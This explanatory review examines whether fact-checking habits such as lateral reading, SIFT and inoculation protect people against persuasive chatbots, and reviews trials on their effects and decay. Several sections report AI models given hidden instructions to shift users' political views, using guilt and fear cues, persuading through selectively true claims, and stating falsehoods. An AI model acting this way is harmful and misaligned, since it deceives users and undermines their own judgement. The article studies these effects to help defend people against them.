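# Can taught verification habits protect people against persuasive AI systems?

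## What verification habits are and what persuasive AI is

A verification habit is a taught routine for checking a claim or its source against information outside the message. The best-known routines date from the late 2010s, when teachers and researchers wanted to help students deal with misleading websites and social media posts. Persuasive AI is newer, and the term covers chatbots that somebody has instructed or trained to move users towards a particular view. Nearly all of them run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can adapt its next argument to the user's last objection.

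Suppose a resident rates her support for denser housing in her neighbourhood at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. She asks a chatbot what would happen if the city relaxed its zoning rules, but someone has given the chatbot a hidden instruction to raise her support. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran a similar exchange with 1,992 Americans. People who started below 40 talked to a model instructed to raise their support, and people who started above 60 talked to one instructed to lower it.

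Users who don't know a chatbot is slanted are mostly looking something up. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans ask chatbots about obscure political topics, such as multifamily housing, without telling them that some of the chatbots had a partisan slant. About 81% of the opening questions simply asked what the topic was.

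With some training, the resident can start checking before the chatbot's first answer. She can ask who runs it and search for the company or campaign behind it. That might reveal an owner with money in construction, though probably not the instruction itself. When the chatbot claims that rents fell in another city after a similar reform, she can open a new tab and see what a newspaper or a university housing centre reports about that city. If the chatbot cites a study, she can find it and see whether it measured rents or only building permits. Two replies later, the chatbot tells a story about a young nurse who cannot afford to live near her hospital. The resident can look up little of this, but she can notice that one person's story has replaced evidence about the city. If every claim she looked up was accurate, she can still search for the best case on the other side.

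In the most persuasive set-ups that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly 30% of them were inaccurate. Checking every claim would take about 22 minutes at one minute each.

### Lateral reading and SIFT

Lateral reading is the habit of opening a new tab to see what independent sources say about a page before judging its content. The idea comes from watching people who are good at it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked ten professional fact checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates to judge live websites while thinking aloud. Participants could click on links, leave the site and search elsewhere.

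In one task, participants compared two articles about bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The names are easy to confuse and both sites look official. Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable, while five of the ten historians equivocated and 60% of the students chose the College. Participants' conclusions about the College's site were also scored for quality from 0 to 2. Fact checkers averaged 2.0, historians 0.7 and students 0.16.

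The fact checkers did well because they left the College's page quickly, after about half a minute on average. One left after eight seconds, searched Google for the organisation's name and had an accurate picture of it in under two minutes. Most historians stayed and read closely, as they were trained to, and the article's list of references reassured seven of the ten. Nine students never left the site.

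A second task used minimumwage.com, which looks like a research institute's work but was produced by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm, compared with six historians and 40% of the students. In a third task, which asked who had paid for a lawsuit over teacher tenure in California, the students were the quickest to find a name, taking 1 minute 42 seconds on average, while the fact checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. But many students took the name from a partisan site and stopped there. The fact checkers read down the search results before opening any, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, and usually confirmed the answer in another source.

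This study was small, and its participants differed in many ways before it began. Fact checkers know a great deal about which outlets deserve trust, and opening a new tab is of limited use to someone who cannot tell a good search result from a bad one. Two of the historians also read much as the fact checkers did. The comparison describes well what skilled people do, but the participants received no teaching, so it doesn't show whether a few lessons can pass on the skill.

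Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy educator, turned similar practices into a short routine. He had taught "four moves" since 2017, and Caulfield (2019), in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, gave them the name by which most teachers now know them:

- **Stop.** Ask whether you know the source and its reputation before reading on or sharing. Stop again if the checking starts to run away with you.
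- **Investigate the source.** Find out who is speaking, with what expertise and what agenda. A video on the benefits of milk reads differently once you know that the dairy industry made it.
- **Find better coverage.** Look for more trusted or more thorough reporting on the same claim.
- **Trace** claims, quotes and media back to their original context.

Lateral reading underlies at least two of the four SIFT moves. The routine is meant to be quick. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) suggests taking about sixty seconds to learn where something comes from.

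### Four kinds of protection

SIFT combines two activities, and in a conversation with AI the first can be much harder than the second. *Checking a source* means asking who is speaking and what they stand to gain. *Checking a claim* means asking whether it is true, regardless of who said it. Caulfield's example is a report from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" that koalas have just gone extinct. The best response may be to forget about the foundation and see what other sources say about koalas. Similarly, the resident may learn very little about who wrote her chatbot's instructions, but she can check its claims about rents as easily as anyone else's.

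The other two protections do not require her to leave the conversation. *Inoculation*, named after vaccination, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative message or technique, with its refutation, so that they resist it later. Some versions are games. *Measuring what matters*, a study of how to test students' source checking, describes one in which players learned about tactics such as emotional content and attacks on opponents, then rated screenshots of invented tweets. One tweet announced a worldwide rise of left-wing extremist groups, and players were supposed to see it as an attempt to polarise. Yet the magazine *Foreign Policy* has run a very similar headline about far-right extremism. A reader who goes by technique alone would distrust both, even though looking up the magazine would show that it is well regarded.

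A *warning* is a short notice, given before a conversation, that the AI may be trying to persuade. Orchinik and Rand's warning told people that language models sometimes have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. Psychologists have long argued that people resist persuasion more once they recognise the attempt. Warnings are attractive because they require no searching and hardly any skill, but they give people no information about which of the chatbot's claims are wrong.

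### Persuasion, manipulation and selective truth

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines *persuasion* as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the benign kind, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, which the listener is free to weigh. *Manipulation* bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a type of manipulation.

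The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead emphasizes influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. The two definitions usually cover the same conduct, but they can differ once a user has been warned. A user who knows that the chatbot is using her guilt to pressure her is aware of the influence, but the pressure may still work.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it disregards their right to make up their own minds. Harm in the outcome occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and leaves them worse off. Their experiments on public policy show that the two can be only loosely related. A model instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model with the same hidden goal but no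 such instruction. The two models did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people. Someone who had learned to spot the cues would have caught the first model far more often, even though it was not necessarily more dangerous to them.

Being persuaded is not in itself a harm, because people need to be able to change their minds to learn. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. The model was instructed to persuade them without fabricating evidence, and it shifted many people towards the economists' position. It shifted them less when they had first read that it leaned towards the opposing party. If the economists are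 right, that notice made the model less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs.

Good changes of mind are harder to identify when experts disagree. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one standard by comparing the opinion shifts that follow a conversation with AI to those in deliberative polls, where a cross-section of citizens discusses an issue using balanced briefing material. The polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the study found no evidence that the AI conversations did.

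*Selective truth* is persuasion by accurate claims chosen to favour one side, and it is hard for any checker to handle. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model argued for conspiracy theories under instructions to say only accurate things. When the model complied, it had 64% of the unrestricted model's effect. It stressed suggestive facts and left out context that would have made them less convincing. The paper distinguishes the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and most claim checking tests only local truth.

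It is less clear how common selective truth is outside such experiments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied human and AI persuaders who were free to lie. The AI made false statements in 51% of its conversations and misleading but true ones in 37%. Persuaders almost never relied on misleading but true statements alone (51 of 3,563 conversations), which is mildly encouraging for claim checking. But these persuaders were arguing about questions with a right answer. Someone defending a wrong answer soon runs short of true things to say, while someone arguing either side of housing policy has plenty.

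### How researchers measure protection

*Discernment* is the ability to tell accurate from misleading material, which is different from doubting everything more. Suppose a student rates the credibility of true articles at 70 out of 100 on average and false ones at 50. If a lesson lowers her average for false articles to 35 and leaves the true ones at 70, her discernment has improved. If it also lowers the true ones to 55, the gap is 20 points, as before, and she has only become more suspicious.

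*Transfer* is the use of a skill in a setting other than the one where the person learned it. A student who practised checking websites and then checks a chatbot's claims has transferred the skill.

*Decay* is the shrinking of a training effect over time. Researchers have to test people again weeks or months later to detect it, because a test on the last day of a course cannot. Some add a *booster*, a short repeat of the training meant to slow the loss.

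*Uptake* is the share of occasions on which a person who could check does so. *Measuring what matters* reports how 109 school students judged a climate website backed by fossil fuel money. Before five hour-long lessons, 7% of their answers showed an attempt at lateral reading. Afterwards, 61% did. The other 39% showed no sign of it, even though the students had a live internet connection.

Studies of training mostly report their results as a *standardised effect size*, written *d* or *g* (the second includes a small correction for sample size). It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

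*d* = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of *g* = 0.29 is a little over 4 points and an effect of *g* = 0.55 is a little over 8. The effect size also determines the chance that a randomly chosen trained person outscores a randomly chosen untrained one, provided that scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width. That chance is 50% with no effect, about 58% at *g* = 0.29 and about 65% at *g* = 0.55.

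Persuasion studies more often report *attitude change*, which is how far a person's stated view moves towards the persuader's side, in points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the control groups of Orchinik and Rand, for example, it averaged about 8 points. This figure can't be compared directly with a *g* from a test about websites, because the two use different units and measure different things.

### The chain that protection requires

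A verification habit protects the resident in front of her chatbot only if she learned it, remembers it, uses it in this conversation, and using it changes what she ends up believing. Failure at any step removes the benefit, so moderate losses add up quickly. If 80% of the people who reach each step complete it, only 41% complete all four.

Many people are never taught verification habits. The Conversation's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* cites a survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers in which only 39% said they had received any instruction in evaluating the claims they saw on social media. People who are taught the habits also forget them over time. The 61% in the climate exercise probably overstates how often people use these habits in daily life, because the exercise told students to judge a website, while an ordinary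 chat about zoning doesn't prompt anyone to judge the chatbot.

The last link is easy to overlook. Some students in that exercise did leave the site and learned that it took money from companies like Exxon Mobil, but they concluded that this backing made it credible. Fisher and colleagues found a similar problem with slanted chatbots. About 54% of the people who talked to one recognised its bias on their own, which is roughly what a source check is supposed to reveal, but their opinions moved about as much as everyone else's. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it did not randomly assign who would notice the bias.

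## How much teaching people to check sources improves their judgement

Researchers have studied whether people can learn a verification habit far more than whether they remember it or use it at home. The broadest summary of the research on learning is a meta-analysis by Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025). *Judging a text by its author* pooled the results of 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. Each study compared people who had some training in judging sources with people who had none. Half of the studies involved adolescents, and most took place in schools or universities. The median programme lasted 90 minutes, although a few ran for weeks or months.

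Fendt and colleagues left out programmes that taught people only to check claims. Their results therefore concern source checking.

### The average and the spread

On average, training improved people's results by *g* = 0.42, or about 6 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. That gives a trained person about a 62% chance of outscoring an untrained one.

The average effect of the 64 programmes is almost certainly positive. Its 95% confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about the average, runs from 0.35 to 0.49. For a school about to buy one programme, the 95% prediction interval is more relevant, because it is the range in which the effect found by a new study of the same general kind should usually fall. It runs from −0.33 to 1.17. Further studies would narrow this range much less than they would narrow the confidence interval, because most of the prediction interval's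 width reflects real differences between programmes, learners and tests.

If effects follow a bell curve, this interval implies that about one in seven is below zero and about one in six is above 0.8, which most researchers would call large. A negative effect means the trained group did worse than the comparison group, which in most of these studies received some other lesson. The choice of test also adds to the spread, because the interval describes a single effect rather than a programme's average across everything the researchers measured. The 64 studies contributed 246 effects, or about four each.

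Fendt and colleagues tested whether features such as the teaching approach, the setting and the participants' education might explain why some programmes work better than others. When they put all the features that had mattered individually into one model, the share of variation in results that chance cannot account for fell only from 87% to 85%. A programme's design is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work.

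The average may also be somewhat too high, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Several standard checks found no sign of missing studies, but correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects lowered the estimate to 0.36. Fendt and colleagues conclude that publication bias is unlikely to be a serious problem.

About 51% of the effects that Fendt and colleagues analysed were statistically significant. They also used a method called the z-curve, which estimates from the pattern of significant results what share of all the tests researchers ran, published or not, would have been significant. The estimate was 16%, with an interval from 6% to 32%. A gap that large usually means that many unsuccessful tests went unreported, so the result is less reassuring than they suggest. The estimate is rough, and the 108 effects that they could correct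 for differences between groups before the training had a higher average, 0.54. Still, 0.36 seems at least as reasonable a working figure as 0.42.

### Lateral reading's uncertain lead

Fendt and colleagues sorted the programmes into lateral reading and three older approaches. *Sourcing* teaches people to ask who made a document, when and for what purpose. *Historical thinking* also teaches them to place a document in its period and compare it with others, as historians do. *Multiple document literacy* teaches people to combine several texts that may conflict.

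| | Number of effects | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By approach** | | | |
| Lateral reading | 43 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Historical thinking | 30 | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Sourcing | 101 | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 |
| Multiple document literacy | 72 | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.45 |
| **By outcome** | | | |
| Source knowledge | 38 | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| Search behaviour | 49 | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
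| Reasoning about credibility | 82 | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Credibility judgement | 77 | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.40 |

Lateral reading has the highest average, but its lead is statistically weak. Its effects were 0.18 larger than those of the other three approaches combined (*p* = .093). If the approaches were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 9% of the time, and most psychologists ask for less than 5%. Fendt and colleagues chose a 10% threshold to miss fewer real effects. That is defensible, but they also tested many other features, and some comparisons will pass a lenient threshold by luck.

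Only 14 of the 64 studies in the meta-analysis taught lateral reading, and their results varied widely, with a prediction interval from −0.34 to 1.44. The meta-analysis therefore adds only modest support for ranking lateral reading first. There is still a good practical reason to prefer it for the web, since it requires less reading than the alternatives.

### Why people learn the procedure better than the verdict

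Training improved search behaviour by 0.51, where search behaviour means what people do to check a source, such as comparing it with others. It improved credibility judgement by only 0.29. This is the conclusion people reach about a source, for example when they rate three trustworthy and three untrustworthy websites. The discussion in *Judging a text by its author* describes the gains as comparable across outcomes, but the difference between these two was significant in its own analysis (*p* = .044).

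Training increases checking more than it improves judgement, partly because many people would have been right anyway and some who check still get it wrong. Suppose training raises the share of people who check a source from 20% to 50%. If people who check reach the right verdict 80% of the time, and those who don't check manage 60% from general knowledge and luck, correct verdicts rise by only 6 percentage points, from 64% to 70%.

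Checking can fail at several points, including the search itself. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025) found that the quality of people's search results depended on which parts of an article inspired their first query and how they reworded it. Someone who searches for a misleading article's own catchphrase may mostly find other sites that repeat it. Participants seemed to write better queries when they read the search listings in full, probably because the listings supplied words that weren't from the article. The researchers' attempts to coach people to search better had limited success.

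People also have to recognise a good result and draw the right conclusion from it. The students who took Exxon Mobil's backing of a climate website as a mark of quality had followed the procedure correctly. A teacher needs only a minute to demonstrate opening a new tab, and the action is the same for every website. But it takes years to learn what a lobby group is or which health charities doctors respect, and the knowledge needed differs from topic to topic.

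The gap between how much training improves people's use of the taught strategies and how much it improves their conclusions may be even wider than the averages suggest, because some tests combine the two in one score. Fendt and colleagues criticise some studies because participants who reached the right conclusion without the taught strategy could receive the lowest possible score. On such a test, a programme can raise scores substantially without improving anyone's conclusions.

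### Six lessons in a school district

The best-known classroom trial of lateral reading took place in the six high schools of an urban district in the American Midwest in spring 2019. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 students who took six lessons over three months with 228 who took the usual government course. The researchers trained the teachers, who gave the lessons. Because of an earlier pilot with 441 students on the West Coast, the researchers had decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

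In the third lesson, the teacher displays the website of the Against Malaria Foundation and shows why someone who looked only at the site might distrust it. The address ends in ".com", the design is plain and there is a red tab for donations. Groups of students then search for the organisation and find that it is a respected British charity, which the evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective.

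The next example is a tweet about health by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. It contains a specific fact and a link, and many students would find it convincing. A search reveals that Mercola sells controversial supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned him in 2005, 2006 and 2011 about illegal claims for his company's products. The pairing is clever because Mercola looks respectable while the trustworthy source, the charity, looks doubtful, so a student who simply became more suspicious would misjudge the charity.

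The test was less balanced than the lesson. Students answered the same seven questions before and after the course, with new material each time. For instance, they had to say why an article on millennials' spending habits "presented by" Bank of America might not be trustworthy, and whether a stranger's photo of deformed flowers was good evidence about the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Five tasks asked about a single source, and in four of them students were supposed to find a reason to doubt it. The fifth used a well-maintained Wikipedia page. The test plan that Wineburg and colleagues published lists lateral reading as a skill assessed in only one task, about a climate website with funding from fossil fuel companies. The other tasks mostly tested whether students could recognise a conflict of interest, missing evidence or a misleading web address.

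In *A 'Good News' Story*, Sawchuk (2020) reported on an early version of the study, in which students taught to check sources improved by about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, compared with just over half a point for the others. That is an advantage of about two points, or 14% of the scale. Black students and students who didn't speak English at home seemed to improve less than their classmates, though the evidence for this was preliminary.

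*It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), Stanford's account of the published version, reports that the taught students doubled their scores but still earned only half of the possible points. The two accounts do not match exactly, since a 2.5-point gain that doubled the score would bring it to 5 out of 14, which is less than half. Both describe students who started very low and improved considerably but still had much room for improvement.

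Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else. But the team randomised only six schools, so one unusually good or bad school could have affected the result. The researchers also wrote both the lessons and the test.

### A college civics course

In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) studied first-year students at a large public university in the north-eastern United States. Four instructors each taught at least one class with a fact-checking curriculum and at least one without it, so differences between teachers were less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the curriculum. In all, 136 students received the curriculum and 94 took the ordinary civics course.

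The curriculum taught Caulfield's "four moves", the forerunner of SIFT. Instructors demonstrated them over three class sessions. Students learned to add "Wikipedia" to a search for an unfamiliar organisation, to look for coverage of a claim in Google News and to find earlier copies of a picture with a reverse image search. Two weeks later, they spent three more sessions checking online material about immigration. For one of their three homework assignments, they had to investigate a photograph that supposedly showed a child in a cage at an immigration facility.

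For the test, students rated how far they trusted four items and explained why. Some items were accurate, including a news story with the unlikely headline "School District Arms Students with Rocks". Brodsky and colleagues scored each explanation from 0 to 4. Students who only described or reacted to the item received 1 point. Those who searched elsewhere received 3 if they drew the wrong conclusion or researched something irrelevant, and 4 if they judged the item correctly.

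Before the course, 7% of students earned a 4 on any item. Afterwards, students who had taken it averaged 2.22 points per item, compared with 1.15 for those in ordinary classes. They earned a 4 on about a quarter of the items, while the other students almost never did.

Success depended heavily on the type of item. Students who had been taught to check sources earned full marks on 44% of the items labelled as fake news, 29% of the photographs and 24% of the medical items. They earned full marks on 14% of the items about sources with a stake in the issue, which were a tweet about gun owners from the campaign group MoveOn and a video about coal from the National Mining Association. These items most resemble a persuasive chatbot, because a source with a stake in the issue may still be making an accurate claim.

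Of the 136 students taught, 83 earned a 4 at least once, but 53 never did, even after six class sessions. Prior knowledge of the media did not distinguish the two groups, nor did how often students said they checked things. Before the course, students overall said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often" for school work, yet hardly any used it on the test. Surveys that ask people whether they check their sources are therefore a weak guide to whether they do.

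The scoring makes the improvement in judgement hard to isolate. A student who never left the page but correctly distrusted a baking soda cure for cancer would receive 1 point, the same as a student who believed in it. Each item also carried a label such as "fake news" or "photographic evidence", which gave students a hint they would not get in real life. The trial is convincing evidence that a few weeks of teaching can get many students to check when an assignment asks them to evaluate something, but much weaker evidence of how many more correct judgements they made.

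### A trial with German adults

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a larger and more recent randomised trial, which compared source checking with claim checking. The 2,666 participants were representative of adults in Germany. One group learned to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones by reading laterally. Another learned to search online for evidence about specific claims, and a control group received neither lesson.

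Both lessons slightly improved discernment, but not all of the improvements were statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, the lesson on lateral reading reduced people's trust in untrustworthy sources, while the lesson on searching for claims increased their trust in trustworthy ones. Participants in both groups also appeared to look up more information, and there was no evidence that either lesson backfired.

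Two weeks later, the trained groups' discernment was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. Discernment had improved in every group, including the one without training, so the control group may have caught up, rather than the trained groups forgetting what they had learned. Taking the first test could have made people more attentive to sources, for example, or more familiar with the kind of question. If so, the lessons gave people only a temporary advantage, which untrained people could make up fairly easily.

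The finding also does not rule out a modest lasting benefit, because a trial can miss a small effect. Other studies of brief training have mixed results. Berger and Kerkhof found that a short media literacy lesson still helped people tell false from correct information two weeks later, but Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on 459 Swedish students.

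### Why classrooms might do better

Taken at face value, the results from the American classrooms were much better than those from the German trial. Practice may explain the difference. The high school students had about five hours of lessons, and the college students had six class sessions and homework, while a short online lesson leaves little time for practice. In the college course, students who earned a 4 at least once had attempted more of the homework (2.2 assignments on average, against 1.8), but Brodsky and colleagues point out that these students may simply have been more diligent.

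The meta-analysis weakly supports the practice explanation. Programmes with several sessions had an average effect of 0.46, compared with 0.38 for single sessions and 0.37 for passive materials such as videos, but Fendt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these averages. For lateral reading, each additional 100 minutes of training was associated with an effect about 0.10 larger. The comparison between formats could understate the value of practice, because researchers often test people immediately after a video, whereas students in a long course may have weeks to forget what they learned.

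Feedback may be another advantage of having a teacher, who can see that a student has trusted the first search result and explain what went wrong. Teachers seemed to matter in the college course, where the odds of earning a 4 were about four times as high in one instructor's classes as in another's, after allowing for other differences. Yet in the meta-analysis, programmes without a human trainer did as well as ordinary classes, with average effects of 0.46 and 0.45. Programmes with fewer than five learners per trainer averaged 0.94, but that average comes from only three effects.

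Students may also try harder, because lessons and homework count towards a course. Motivation probably matters a great deal, since checking sources is largely a matter of making the effort. Too few studies have measured motivation for Fendt and colleagues to say how much it matters. They found that teaching had smaller effects in informal settings (0.31) than in schools (0.42) or universities (0.49), which fits this explanation but also several others.

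The tests probably explain much of the contrast. Both American trials used material from the Stanford group that wrote the high school lessons, and the same photo of deformed flowers from Fukushima appeared in both tests. In the college trial, some test items came from the same fact-checking blog as the homework. Students who have practised on a certain kind of web page will do well on similar pages, but their scores will overstate how well they would handle unfamiliar material.

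The college trial also gave most of its marks for searching, while the German researchers reported discernment, which usually improves less. They too found signs that people searched more. The results from German adults and American students may therefore differ less than they appear to, because both groups improved more at looking things up than at judging them.

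## How long the training lasts

The resident with the zoning chatbot may have had her last lesson on checking sources months or years ago. She may have forgotten how to check, or she may remember and not bother. Another lesson would help if she has forgotten, but it would do little if she knows how and has stopped doing it. Meanwhile, the change in attitude that a chatbot causes can last for weeks.

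The two-week result from Germany doesn't establish how fast training fades, and few studies test people after a month or more. The most detailed of those concern inoculation rather than source checking. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans that tested inoculation as a text, a game and a short video.

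### How fast inoculation fades

The text dealt with one false claim, that climate scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. It described the scientific consensus and prepared readers for a misleading petition that suggests otherwise. Readers then saw the petition, immediately or about 8 or 29 days later, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The correct answer is 97%. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among people who saw the petition without the text, and rose from 85% to 92% among those who had just read the text.

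In the game, *Bad News*, players pretend to be producers of fake news and practise six techniques, such as polarisation and conspiratorial reasoning. Afterwards they rated the reliability of misleading social media posts. The 30-second video explained how emotional language can mislead. Viewers then rated how manipulative they found emotional and neutral posts, as a measure of discernment.

| Effect compared with no inoculation (*d*) | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
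|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |
| Video (same people tested twice) | 0.30 | No test | 0.23 |

A half-life, the time an effect takes to halve, makes these losses easier to compare. If an effect falls from *d*₁ to *d*₂ in *t* days at a steady rate, then

half-life = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*d*₁ ÷ *d*₂)

The text's effect fell from 0.74 to 0.38 in the first 8 days, which implies a half-life of about 8 days. It then fell to 0.28 over the next 21 days, which implies a half-life of about 47 days. At the initial rate, it would have fallen to about 0.07 by day 29.

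Maertens and colleagues compare this pattern to the forgetting curve, the finding that people forget fastest right after learning. They call the decay exponential, but an exponential curve has a constant half-life, and these estimates suggest that the half-life lengthens over time. If so, whatever people retain after the first week or two might last a good while.

The estimates are too rough to show how quickly the effect fades. Different people took each test, so some of the apparent decay may reflect who happened to be in each group. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.58 to 0.90 immediately after training, from 0.21 to 0.56 after 8 days, and from 0.09 to 0.47 after 29 days. All three are compatible with a steady half-life of 16 days, or with no further loss after the first 8 days. Nearly half of the people due back after a month did not return, and those who returned may have been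 unusually conscientious.

Taking a test refreshes the lesson, which was a good reason to use different people for each test. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Maertens and others with a 15-minute game. The game's benefits wore off within two months, but stayed intact for three months in people who were tested repeatedly.

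Repeated testing probably makes the video's effect seem to last longer than it does. The people who still showed an effect of 0.23 after 29 days had already taken the same kind of test on the first day. When different people took each test, the video's effect stopped being significant within two weeks. Maertens and colleagues write in their summary that video inoculation can remain effective for a month, but their evidence comes from people who had extra practice.

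The game's effect may not have disappeared as completely as the table suggests. The experiment ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The game's estimated effect of 0.24 after 9 days is close to the text's 0.28 after 29 days, which was statistically significant in a larger sample. The game was also tested only on misleading posts, so it is unclear whether players had learned to recognise manipulation or had just become more suspicious.

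Readers of the text had the easiest of the three tasks. They were tested on a specific fact they had read about a petition, whereas players of the game had to recognise a general technique in posts they had never seen. Lateral reading is more like the game, because people learn it to deal with unfamiliar sources. The effects of a lesson in source checking may therefore fade faster than the text's half-life suggests.

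### Memory, motivation and boosters

In the traditional explanation of inoculation, a warning makes people feel that somebody may try to mislead them, and this sense of threat motivates them to argue back. On this view, the effect fades as the feeling wears off. In the rival explanation, it fades because people forget what they learned.

Maertens and colleagues measured memory with a quiz about the lesson and motivation by asking how much people wanted to resist misinformation. In the last video experiment, they also tried to strengthen memory and motivation separately. About nine days after the first video, one group watched a threat booster, which had emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but didn't explain how such content works. Another group watched a memory booster, which explained the technique again without the music or the warning. A third group watched the original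 video again, and a fourth watched something unrelated.

After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 in the group with the memory booster, 0.26 with the threat booster, 0.25 with the repeated video and 0.23 with no booster. The effect in the memory booster group was larger than the first video's effect on the day people watched it.

Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they said they were. Boosters that repeated the content improved memory but did not make people more motivated. Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than motivation for how long inoculation lasts, and that motivation helps mostly by making people remember more.

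The case against motivation is weaker than it looks, because the threat booster barely changed motivation (*d* = 0.02). The experiment therefore could not show what a real increase would have done.

Remembering the training better did not reliably protect people better. Watching the original video again improved memory slightly more than the memory booster did (0.33 against 0.27), but discernment was about the same as with no booster. Reading the climate text a second time improved memory by 0.74 but resistance to the petition by only 0.19, which was not significant. A five-minute booster game also improved memory without producing significant protection after 29 days.

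Orosz, Faragó and colleagues (2024), in *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, tested a more motivational approach in an experiment with 801 people in Hungary, where pro-government media regularly carry misinformation. Their ten-minute exercise treated young adults as their family's digital experts, who could help older relatives recognise false stories. Four weeks later, with no booster, participants who did the exercise were better than a control group at telling false news from real news. The benefit was clearest for false stories that favoured the government.

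This result suggests that the effect of giving people a good reason to check can last as long as the effect of a memorable lesson. But the exercise also gave people advice on spotting false news, so motivation may not explain the whole effect. The researchers also had not registered their hypotheses in advance, which gave them more freedom to find a favourable result.

Booster reminders still look worthwhile, although there is little evidence for any particular kind. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that inoculation lasts a week or more without reminders and can last three months or more with them. Maertens and colleagues also found that the 30-second video worked as well as a version lasting nearly two minutes, and they suggest using the time saved for reminders. A short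 quiz may be the easiest reminder, since just taking the test seems to have prolonged the effect.

### Spreading lessons out

Teachers can also build repetition into a course from the start by spreading lessons over a longer period. In laboratory studies, this spaced practice reliably helps people remember facts, but judging a website requires more than remembering facts.

Foot-Seymour and Wiseheart (2022), in *Judging the credibility of websites*, tested spaced practice with 716 Ontario pupils, most about 12 years old. Every pupil had the same three lessons, either on consecutive days or a week apart. The lessons taught them to consider a website's design, authority, content and purpose. Thirty-five days after the last lesson, pupils had to recall these four categories, then rate two new websites and explain their ratings in writing.

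Pupils with weekly lessons recalled 2.58 categories on average, compared with 2.30 for those with daily lessons. The difference was not significant once the analysis allowed for variation between classes. When judging the websites, the two groups used almost exactly the same number of categories and gave equally accurate ratings. Both groups explained their ratings much better than before the course, so they had retained a good deal of what they learned after 35 days.

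An earlier trial with 558 pupils found a clear advantage for weekly lessons in what pupils recalled and used. In that trial, a researcher taught every lesson and kept reminding pupils to use the categories. In the later one, the pupils' own teachers led most of the lessons, some without having read the plans. Spacing may help only when the teaching is consistent, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

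Neither trial tested lateral reading. One of the four things pupils learned to consider was a website's design, which misled many of the historians and students whom Wineburg and McGrew observed. The trials are therefore more useful for deciding when to hold lessons than for deciding what to teach.

### Three months after a lesson in Sweden

The most discouraging follow-up is *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025), the study behind Uppsala University's report. The study compared three groups of students, 459 in total, at a Swedish upper secondary school. One group played *Bad News* for about half an hour, another spent the same time on a fact-checking workshop called News Evaluator, and the third did neither. The first two groups then discussed the activity with their teacher.

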